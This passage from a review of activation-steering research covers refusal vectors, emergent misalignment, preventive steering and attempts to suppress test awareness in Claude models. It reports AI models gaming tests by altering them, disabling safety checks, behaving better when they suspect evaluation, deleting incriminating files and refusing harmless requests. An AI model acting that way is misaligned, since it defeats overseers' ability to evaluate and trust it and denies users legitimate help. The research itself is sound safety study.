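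The researchers also tested a faster version that estimates the scores from gradients, and a version that zeroes each head instead of patching it. They applied all three methods to Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, with 50 prompt pairs for each of three tasks: making the model refuse, making it less sycophantic and making it answer in verse. A reply counted as a success only if a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave it the highest score for the intended quality, for relevance and for fluency.

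The table gives success rates in per cent for steering with a difference of means. Each figure is an average over 120 settings, the combinations of 12 shares of heads (from 1% to 100%) and 10 steering strengths. The probe column uses the selection method from *Inference-Time Intervention*.

| Model and task | GCM, patching | GCM, gradients | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 46 | 41 | 20 | 25 |
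| Qwen, less sycophancy | 78 | 80 | 66 | 64 |
| Qwen, verse | 28 | 30 | 17 | 17 |
| OLMo, refusal | 55 | 55 | 58 | 28 |
| OLMo, less sycophancy | 70 | 69 | 64 | 53 |
| OLMo, verse | 34 | 36 | 12 | 11 |
| SOLAR, refusal | 24 | 23 | 14 | 13 |
| SOLAR, less sycophancy | 79 | 78 | 71 | 60 |
| SOLAR, verse | 46 | 46 | 15 | 13 |

Patching did better than probes in eight of the nine rows, but its advantage depended on how the researchers then steered the heads. When they overwrote each head with its average output on the contrasting prompts, probes did much better than patching at producing verse in Qwen (45% against 20%) and SOLAR (33% against 13%). When they trained the steering vectors on examples of the desired replies, the choice of heads mattered less. Over all three ways of steering, patching averaged 40%, probes 34% and random heads 27%. Zeroing heads averaged 26%, no better than choosing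 at random.

A user could do better than these averages by picking a good setting. With fewer than 10% of the heads, the best difference-of-means setting produced refusals for 94% of the prompts in Qwen, 96% in OLMo and 64% in SOLAR. But Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had used the same 50 prompts to find the heads and compute the vectors. On new datasets, the success rate was 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for sycophancy.

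Sycophancy had looked like the easiest task on the original prompts, where steering a random 3% of the heads gave a 100% success rate. All of those prompts were about haiku that the user loved or hated. The vector may have captured the user's opinion of a poem, which would help little in the new test, where experts share their views on language technology.

In this study's refusal experiment, every success is a refusal of a harmless request. In one example, the steered model declines to write a speech promoting peace, saying it could appear to promote violence. The judge also assessed only whether the steered reply showed more hesitation than the original, so a reply that hesitates and then complies could count as a success. The experiment therefore shows that steering a few heads is enough to induce refusal, but it doesn't test whether those heads can help a model choose what to refuse.

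In some models and tasks, steering every head at once at low strength worked about as well as steering selected heads. It also had little effect on scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, whereas successfully steering a few selected heads tended to lower them. However, steering every head sometimes made replies less fluent or less relevant.

### What a refusal vector changes inside the model

GCM ranks heads in an unsteered model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) examined what happens after steering. They added a refusal vector at every token in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B.

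Their version of activation patching runs the same prompt with and without the steering vector. At each point in the reply, the researchers give both runs the same text so far and measure the margin $m$ between the steered model's preferred token and the unsteered model's, skipping points where the two tokens are the same. They use gradients at ten strengths of the vector, up to full strength, to estimate how much each connection between two components contributes to $m$, and average the estimates over all points and replies.

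The highest-scoring connections form a circuit $C$. To test it, the researchers steer the model but reset every connection outside the circuit to its unsteered value. The share of the steering effect that remains is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model without steering. Between 8% and 11% of the connections preserved 85% of the effect, and the connections outside the circuit carried almost none of it. Random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10%. These figures describe preferences between tokens in text that a model had already written, so they don't guarantee that the circuit alone would produce a complete refusal.

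For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors, one to predict suitable replies and one from pairs of contrasting replies. The three vectors in each model had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector preserved most of the effect of the others. The similarity between two steering vectors is therefore a poor guide to whether they act through the same parts of the model.

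The researchers then tested whether the vector affects a head's attention pattern (which tokens it draws from) or its values (what it copies from them). They froze each part by replacing it with its state from an unsteered run on the same text. In a separate test, they removed the vector from the input to the MLPs. The table gives the share of 100 harmless requests that the steered models refused.

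| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Attention patterns frozen | 97% | 86% | 93% |
| Values frozen | 43% | 1% | 51% |
| Vector removed from MLP inputs | 71% | 47% | 38% |

The refusal vector evidently changes what the attention heads copy much more than which tokens they attend to. Across these tests and similar ones on harmful requests, freezing the attention patterns reduced the steering effect by 8.83 percentage points on average, compared with 64 points for freezing the values.

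The arithmetic of attention helps to explain this. A head's attention weights $A_{ij}$ always add up to 1. If every token carries the same extra vector $s$, and $W$ is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies, then, leaving aside normalisation, the head's output at token $i$ gains

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, sW = sW$$

whatever its attention pattern is. Each head therefore turns the steering vector into one fixed addition. When Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to these additions, one head in Gemma gave words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". This worked even for steering vectors that gave only meaningless tokens when read directly. Removing just these additions had about three quarters of the effect of freezing the values entirely. The result might be different for a vector added at a single token, because it would then matter whether the head looks at that token.

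Much of a refusal vector is also unnecessary. When the researchers set the entries that the gradients ranked as least useful to zero, most of the effect remained until they had removed about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama, which left about 120 of Llama's 3,072 entries. Removing the smallest entries worked up to about 80%, and removing entries at random up to about 40%, so using gradients may be only slightly better than removing the smallest entries. The remaining entries overlapped across the three types of vector more than expected by chance. The study covers only refusal and one layer per model, so other behaviours may work differently.

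### Different reasons to refuse, the same effect

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, for example because information is missing or because the request assumes the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, each by the difference of means. Most pairs of directions in Gemma-2-9B had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles.

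The directions were tested on 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. The unsteered models handled half of each group correctly, so $R$, $F$ and accuracy all started at 50%. Steering Gemma along the direction for crime-related requests made it refuse everything. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, it refused 100% of the requests it should refuse and 97% of those it should answer. With the direction for incomplete requests, those rates were 92% and 94% for Gemma, and 65% and 70% for Llama-3-8B. Across all 11 directions and three models, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%.

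At these strengths, agreement between the directions is not very informative, because any vector that makes a model refuse everything gives an accuracy of 50%. Weaker steering allows a fairer comparison, and Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off there, with refusals of both groups rising together. They got a similar result by combining the ten SAE features most typical of refused harmful requests, while random features had a much weaker effect. The features for crime-related requests made Llama's judgement clearly worse, leading it to refuse 98% of the requests it should have answered but only 59% of those it should have refused.

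The directions did affect how the models refused. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human made the models stress that they were not human, and steering along the direction for incomplete requests made them briefly express confusion. The SAE features suggest why, since some recur across many kinds of refusal while others are specific to one style or subject. This is consistent with the shared circuits that Cheng and colleagues found, although all of their vectors came from requests involving harm.

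### Steering away from harmful content

Another approach is to try to suppress the model's representations of harm instead of targeting refusal. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for directions tied to harmful subjects rather than to harmful traits learned in training. They trained probes for 55 subjects, such as employment scams and racial hatred, on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each subject had ten prompts, with ten everyday instructions as the harmless comparison.

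The 55 directions were nearly the same. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. This may mean the model has one general representation of harm. The similarity could also come from the design, because all the probes seem to have used the same ten harmless prompts, and anything unusual about those prompts would affect all 55 directions.

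The researchers then subtracted the dominant direction $v$ from an activation $x$ and rescaled the result to its original length:

$$x' = |x|\, \frac{x - \alpha v}{|x - \alpha v|}$$

The unsteered model gave safe replies to 89 of 100 harmful requests, according to Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. Steering in five layers raised this to 100 at the best setting. Moderate steering did not significantly change the model's MMLU score, but steering strong enough to eliminate unsafe replies lowered it slightly.

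Removing the directions had much less effect than steering away from them. Both removing the dominant direction and removing all 55 raised the number of safe replies from 89 to 91. The MMLU score was originally 55%, and it changed to 60% without the dominant direction and 51% without all 55. There is no obvious reason why removing a harm direction should improve the score, so differences of a few points may be noise. The weak effect on safety is less surprising, because removing a probe's direction left most of the information in place. After Shah and colleagues did this, a new probe could still recognise harmful prompts almost as accurately, at 87% on average compared with 90%.

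The results were weaker for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Steering reduced unsafe replies but never eliminated them, and the model's MMLU score hardly changed. The researchers also tested steering against prompts that an automated search had optimised to defeat refusal. Steering lowered the success rate of these prompts from 94% to 50% in Llama, but the rate stayed at 100% in Qwen.

Shah and colleagues did not measure how often the steered models refused harmless requests. Llama Guard's ratings don't reveal these refusals, because a refusal, a harmless answer and nonsense can all count as safe. An MMLU score would show whether a model refuses exam questions, but not whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. There is some reason to expect such refusals, because the probes often reacted to single words. They gave a harm score of 0.92 to "weapon" in a sentence about a chef's kitchen knives,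 and 0.85 to "threat" in a forecast of thunderstorms.

### Steering for something else

A steering vector can also change refusal unintentionally. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Each vector was the difference between activations on multiple-choice answers that show the trait and activations on answers that show its opposite. They used the vectors to steer six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and counted how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered.

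On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of answers by less than 15 percentage points, but steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised it from 4% to 42%. When the prompts contained simple tricks to prevent refusal, steering raised the share by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait.

A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how steering towards it would change the number of harmful requests the models answered. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made them answer more, as one might guess. But steering towards coordination with other AIs, which sounds neutral, or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made them answer fewer.

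Geometry predicted the effects better. Adding a vector $v$ at strength $k$ moves an activation along the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ by

$$k\,(v \cdot \hat{r}) = k\,|v| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If $v$ has length 10 and a cosine of −0.2 with the refusal direction, adding it at strength 1.5 moves the activation by 3 units away from refusal, whatever trait the vector is supposed to represent. Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine with the change in answered requests as they raised the strength from −1.5 to 1.5. With one of the tricks in the prompts, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, where steering hardly changed refusal in this test, so there was little to predict. The published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, but a correlation this strong in five models is unlikely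 to be chance.

The correlation was steepest in the largest models. Li and colleagues take this to mean that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with the refusal direction. Vector length could also contribute, because cosine similarity doesn't measure it and a longer vector at the same angle moves the activation further.

To test whether the overlap causes the shift, the researchers removed it from each vector before steering:

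$$v' = v - (v \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

Removing the overlap reduced the average size of the shift by 11% in the smallest model and by 15% to 25% in the others. With one of the tricks, the average shift in Qwen2.5-14B fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The new vector's shorter length can't account for this, because removing the overlap shortens a vector by only 5% even at a cosine of 0.3. The overlap therefore causes part of the shift, but at least three quarters of the shift remains without it.

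That seems inconsistent with correlations above 0.9. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and that a vector that overlaps with one may overlap with the others. They also suggest that later layers may recreate the removed component. The two measures also differ. The correlation uses the difference between steering forwards and backwards, which cancels out any disruption common to both. The average size of the shift includes that disruption, and removing the overlap would not prevent it.

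The same vectors changed how the Qwen models treated harmless requests. Steering towards self-awareness, which opposes the refusal direction, reduced false refusals as the strength increased, while steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, which overlaps with the refusal direction, caused many more. A vector that appears to make a model safer on harmful requests may therefore only be making it refuse more requests of all kinds.

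## Internal traits behind harmful behaviour, in experiments and in audits

Steering a model towards one trait can change how often it refuses, and training can have similar side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

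The insecure code alone can't explain the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment and reports that the change did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code framed as educational. What the model learned seems to depend on what the answers imply about whoever gives them.

### Bad advice of many kinds

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested how general the effect is. They work at OpenAI, so they could both train GPT-4o and examine its activations. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. After training, they gave the model 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical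 acts.

Training on any of the sets of wrong answers caused misalignment, and training on the sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, reports that after training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

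Wang and colleagues found that the new training caused about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the loss of refusal training can't be the whole cause. They also produced misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model, through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number that carries very little information about how to behave, which suggests that the model already had a general tendency to misbehave that was easy to bring out. The retrained o3-mini sometimes described itself in its chain of thought as having a "bad boy persona".

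### Comparing features before and after training

To look for such a persona inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of the base model. For each feature $i$, they computed

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{before}}$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the feature's average activation over the 44 prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. They then narrowed the list in three stages:

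1. They ranked the features by $\Delta_i$, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o at every token, all at the same strength, and noted which ones made its answers misaligned.
3. For the most effective features, they raised the strength as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The ten strongest features formed the final list.

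The features that increased most were not the ones with the largest effect on behaviour. The feature with the largest effect ranks tenth by increase. None of the nine above it made the final list, but one ranked 573rd did. Without the steering tests, the researchers would have picked the wrong features.

They call the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it is most active on prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by giving the model a role to play. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

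Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The second result is better evidence, because the researchers had selected the features only for causing misalignment. Subtracting the direction almost completely removed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. OpenAI notes that steering strong enough to cause misalignment sometimes makes answers incoherent or cuts them short, and compares adding a single vector to a "blunt instrument".

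The main experiments include no randomly chosen features. The other 990 candidates, which were steered at the same strength in the second stage, partly make up for this. But the same 44 prompts were used to rank and select the features and to measure their effect, which will have exaggerated the effect somewhat.

The paper's title also makes the mechanism sound simpler than it is. On a wider set of prompts, the toxic persona feature led the model to recommend illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did produce them. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures.

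Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. Strengthening a malicious or sarcastic character is an easy way for training to make bad car advice more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to give harmful advice on other subjects, such as robbing banks.

### Restoring the assistant

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some features. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Dupré la Tour applied the same method to the 1,000 features whose activity fell most. Many of the most useful of these features respond to explanations, advice or the start of an answer. The feature whose activity fell most is especially active on the marker that starts each assistant reply.

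Adding this feature's direction back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Every other feature that reduced misalignment made more answers incoherent. But subtracting the helpful features from the original model often did little to make it misaligned. A test that required adding and subtracting a feature to have opposite effects would therefore have rejected some of the features that best repaired the model. Dupré la Tour interprets the results to mean that the toxic persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

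More training can also repair the model without steering. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had misaligned with insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct answers. After about 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After the same number of training steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were misaligned.

The repair was incomplete. On a broader test, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Unrelated good examples seem mainly to stop the fault from spreading, without removing it.

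Other models may be harder to repair than OpenAI's. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a round of training on harmless examples lowered the misalignment score of Gemma3-4B, a small model that also processes images, from 70.7 to 40.8, and steering lowered it less. The models, data and scoring all differ from OpenAI's, so it is unclear why the results differ.

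### A warning during training

The toxic persona feature could help detect misalignment, even without steering. In the models Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. When they mixed good and bad training data, the feature was already more active at 5% bad data, while misaligned answers appeared only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

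In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests that its code had to pass. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, but it was more deceptive in other evaluations and more willing to disable safety checks. The toxic persona feature was also more active in this model.

But monitoring this feature alone would not catch every problem. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on answers written by people, including good ones, sometimes made it give a mix of incoherent and misaligned replies without activating the feature much. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, and the effect largely disappeared when they excluded models that were often incoherent.

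Wang and colleagues also began their search with a known fault and prompts that reliably brought it out. When they ranked features by activity on the training data alone, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But someone would then have had to recognise them as dangerous from the text that activates them. Wang and colleagues add that they compared models before and after brief fine-tuning, whereas developers train their models for much longer and on more varied data.

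### Vectors made from a description

Searching through 2.1 million features makes sense when nobody knows what has changed. A developer who already has a trait in mind, such as malice or sycophancy, can use a quicker method. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Anthropic's "Persona vectors" (2025) introduced an automated method that needs only a written description of the trait.

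*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build the vector for "evil". A model answers the same questions under two system prompts (standing instructions given before the conversation), one telling it to be evil and the other to be helpful. Another model judges the answers, and only questions on which both instructions worked are kept. The vector at each layer is the difference of means between the evil and the helpful answers, so it may also capture a theatrical tone. The developer then chooses the layer where the vector steers the model most strongly.

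A developer can monitor a trait by measuring how far activations lie along such a vector, and can also use the vector to flag training data likely to strengthen the trait. After training, subtracting the vector during generation suppresses the trait. This can work even if the vector was taken from the model before the harmful training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model lowered that share and partly restored the average alignment score. On a separate test of honesty, the steered model scored higher than the original.

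### Adding the bad trait during training

The more surprising use is preventive steering, which adds the evil vector while the model trains on suspect data and removes it afterwards. Suppose the data would normally push the model's activations a distance $s$ along the evil direction. If steering already supplies a distance $\alpha$, the weights only have to learn the rest:

$$\text{shift left in the weights} = s - \alpha$$

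With $s = 3$ and no steering, the finished model is 3 units more evil. With $\alpha = 3$, training puts no pressure on the weights to change along this direction. With $\alpha = 5$, training shifts the weights 2 units the opposite way, and the finished model is less evil than it was at the start. Real training is less tidy, but this arithmetic shows why adding a bad trait during training can leave a model better behaved.

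Kaczér and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four sets of bad answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the subject of the training data. The last defence in the table adds 5% of ordinary training examples, chosen because misaligned models assign the answers in these examples a much lower probability than the original model does.

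| Training data | Questions | No defence | Evil vector | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | General | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | General | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | General | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | General | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Insecure code | Same subject | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal advice | Same subject | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical advice | Same subject | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
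| Security advice | Same subject | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

On average, the evil vector removed 96.6% of the general misalignment and the selected examples removed 94.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap is only weak evidence that the vector works better. The vector also made incoherent answers much rarer.

Besides blocking the spread of misalignment to other subjects, the vector prevented part of the training from working in three of the four subjects. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, because a company that lets customers fine-tune its models wants the models to learn whatever is in the customers' data. A company worried about bad medical advice might see it as a benefit.

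On harmless data, the vector's effect on performance depended on the kind of training. Models that learned from example answers did as well with the vector as without it, or better. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the score was 48.8% with the vector and 41.6% without. Reinforcement learning worked much less well with the vector. It normally raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector at low strength, accuracy did not improve (66.0%), and at the strength used in the other experiments it fell to 38.3%.

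A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes while the vector is disturbing it. When it learns from examples, the right answers are already in the data, and the vector doesn't affect them. Telling the model to be evil in its prompt, a text-based version of the same idea, did not harm reinforcement learning (91.0%).

### A change in refusals that exam scores miss

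Earlier work recommended preventive steering partly because it preserved MMLU scores. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that teach sycophancy or hallucination, while steering with the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points as the strength increased, and the answers stayed coherent.

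Refusals changed far more. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, out of a standard set called HarmBench. The last column shows how strongly the models still expressed the trait. Without steering, this was between 89% and 100%.

| Model | Trait | Harmful requests answered, strength 0 | Strength 3 | Trait left at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
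| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

The hallucination vector affected refusal much more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusal had happened by a strength of 1.25, when the models still expressed more than 96% of the hallucination trait. Training on hallucinated answers seems to have weakened refusal, so the vector may have partly prevented that damage. Alternatively, pushing a model away from making up answers may make it decline more requests of every kind. Tang and colleagues report how the models handled unsafe requests but not how often they refused harmless ones, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

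The result for sycophancy depended on the test. Qwen2.5-14B's HarmBench figure did not change, but its compliance with the unsafe requests in another set, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors during generation, which reduced both traits to below 6% in every model, usually without harming coherence. In Llama, however, subtracting the hallucination vector at full strength cut coherence to 40%. These results can't be compared fairly with those from preventive steering, because the vectors were subtracted from the original models, which already expressed the traits at only 4% to 34%.

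### Suppressing the idea of being tested

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the model would misbehave, because they had trained it to. A developer checking a new model before release may instead find that it behaves well in every test, but perhaps only because it recognises the tests.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes an attempt to deal with this. In one test, 100 invented scenarios gave the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% it said it seemed to be in a test.

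Anthropic's researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this suspicion. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Fantasy / fiction". They computed the other four from pairs of sentences, for example by subtracting the activations at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from those at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered against each vector at every token and counted the misaligned actions.

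| Test | Scenarios | Model mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest with a vector suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | 100 | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 50 | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | not stated | 10% | 0% | 0% | not stated |

On the 100 invented scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The effect on its actions varied, with misaligned action rates between 0% and 5% for most vectors. Suppressing ten random SAE features led to no misaligned actions and reduced mentions of tests by less.

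The 8–9% figure is the highest of 14 results, at steering strengths that the researchers had adjusted by hand to get large effects without garbling the text. It is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The sample is also small. For 8 misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, a 95% interval runs from about 4% to 15%, which includes the 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4. On this test alone, the steered model isn't clearly better than its predecessor. The difference on research sabotage is much larger.

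The random control is useful but incomplete, because Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the ten chosen SAE features but did not rescale the four vectors from sentence pairs. Those four may have disturbed the model more than the random features did, which could account for some of their effect.

One of them produced the example that the card describes in most detail. Without steering, the model refused to delete files that incriminated it, and did not mention a test. With the vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation" suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have put the model into a state where it takes whatever actions are available, or may simply have made it reason less well. Neither explanation would mean that the model had been hiding a wish to delete files.

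The researchers also had an automated auditor hold longer conversations with the model, using 50 prompts. Suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, or the model's representation of the difference between fictional and real, increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and the strongest effects were clearly larger than those of random features. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. It did not behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of these conditions.

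Steering shows the effect of suppressing a representation, but not how much that representation normally influences behaviour. To estimate this, the researchers analysed 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, four of the SAE features predicted misaligned actions only a little better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. It adds that this doesn't have to involve strategic deception, because suspecting a test might just remind the model of its principles.

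### Later models

Anthropic (2026) examined test awareness again in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing this awareness modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic again suggests two explanations. The model may help with misuse more readily in real conversations than in tests, or reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also reason this way with real users.

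According to the same post, the steering made Opus 4.6 talk less about being tested, but may have had little effect on awareness that it did not voice. If the model can still tell a test from real use, its good behaviour under steering is weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

Anthropic reports that suppressing three such vectors in Claude Opus 4.7 increased deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, but still calls the effect modest. By June 2026, Anthropic had also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic described the effects on behaviour so far as "only modest", but considered the trend worth watching.

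It can be hard to determine even how often a model mentions tests. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on that model's safety report, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than other recent models, but data from Petri, its automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

### What outsiders can check

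Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Claude, because the company does not publish the model's weights. Outsiders can't try other vectors, add random ones of the right length or check whether the effect disappears at some strength. They can only question the reasoning, as *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* does. It argues that the card underestimates test awareness. It also points out that most of the models grading the tests come from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

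Researchers can test the method on models they control. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to behave differently when they recognise a test. The experimenters know how such a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so they can check whether suppressing its suspicion brings out that behaviour. They can't check this with Claude, because they don't already know how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

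Outsiders can check much more of the work on emergent misalignment. GPT-4o is closed as well, but Kaczér and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in open Qwen models and published their code. Others can therefore test their claims about preventive steering directly, although their experiments don't test whether OpenAI identified the right features in GPT-4o.

### Audits and deployed models

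A steering method can be good enough for an audit but unsuitable for a deployed model. Anthropic's researchers excluded garbled transcripts from their analysis, and they learned something new from a vector that produced misbehaviour in a few scenarios out of 100. If a company steered a deployed model, users would receive the garbled replies and be exposed to side effects such as the change in refusals that Tang and colleagues found. Preventive steering avoids some of these problems because the developer can test the finished model before anyone uses it.

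The Sonnet 4.5 results don't show that making a deployed model always suspect a test would improve its behaviour, because Anthropic's experiments only suppressed that suspicion. Increasing it might not have the opposite effect, since OpenAI's results with the assistant feature show that opposite changes need not have opposite effects. A suspicious model also might not be much use. In one audit, Sonnet 4.5 played the manager of a mine that was poisoning the water of three villages. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept production going. Without steering, it recognised a test and refused to take part, which would not have helped the villages if they had been real.

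## Whether locating a behaviour shows where to change it

Many of the experiments so far rest on the assumption that the component that produced a behaviour is the place to change it. Researchers often also reason in reverse, taking a successful change as evidence that they had found the right component. The best-known test of the assumption concerns stored facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

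### Tracing a fact and editing it

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a form of activation patching. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the undamaged run into the damaged one, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the probability returns:

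$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in fairly early MLP layers. They therefore designed their editing method, ROME, to change one weight matrix in such a layer so that the model gives a new, false answer, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The success of an edit is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieves:

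$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

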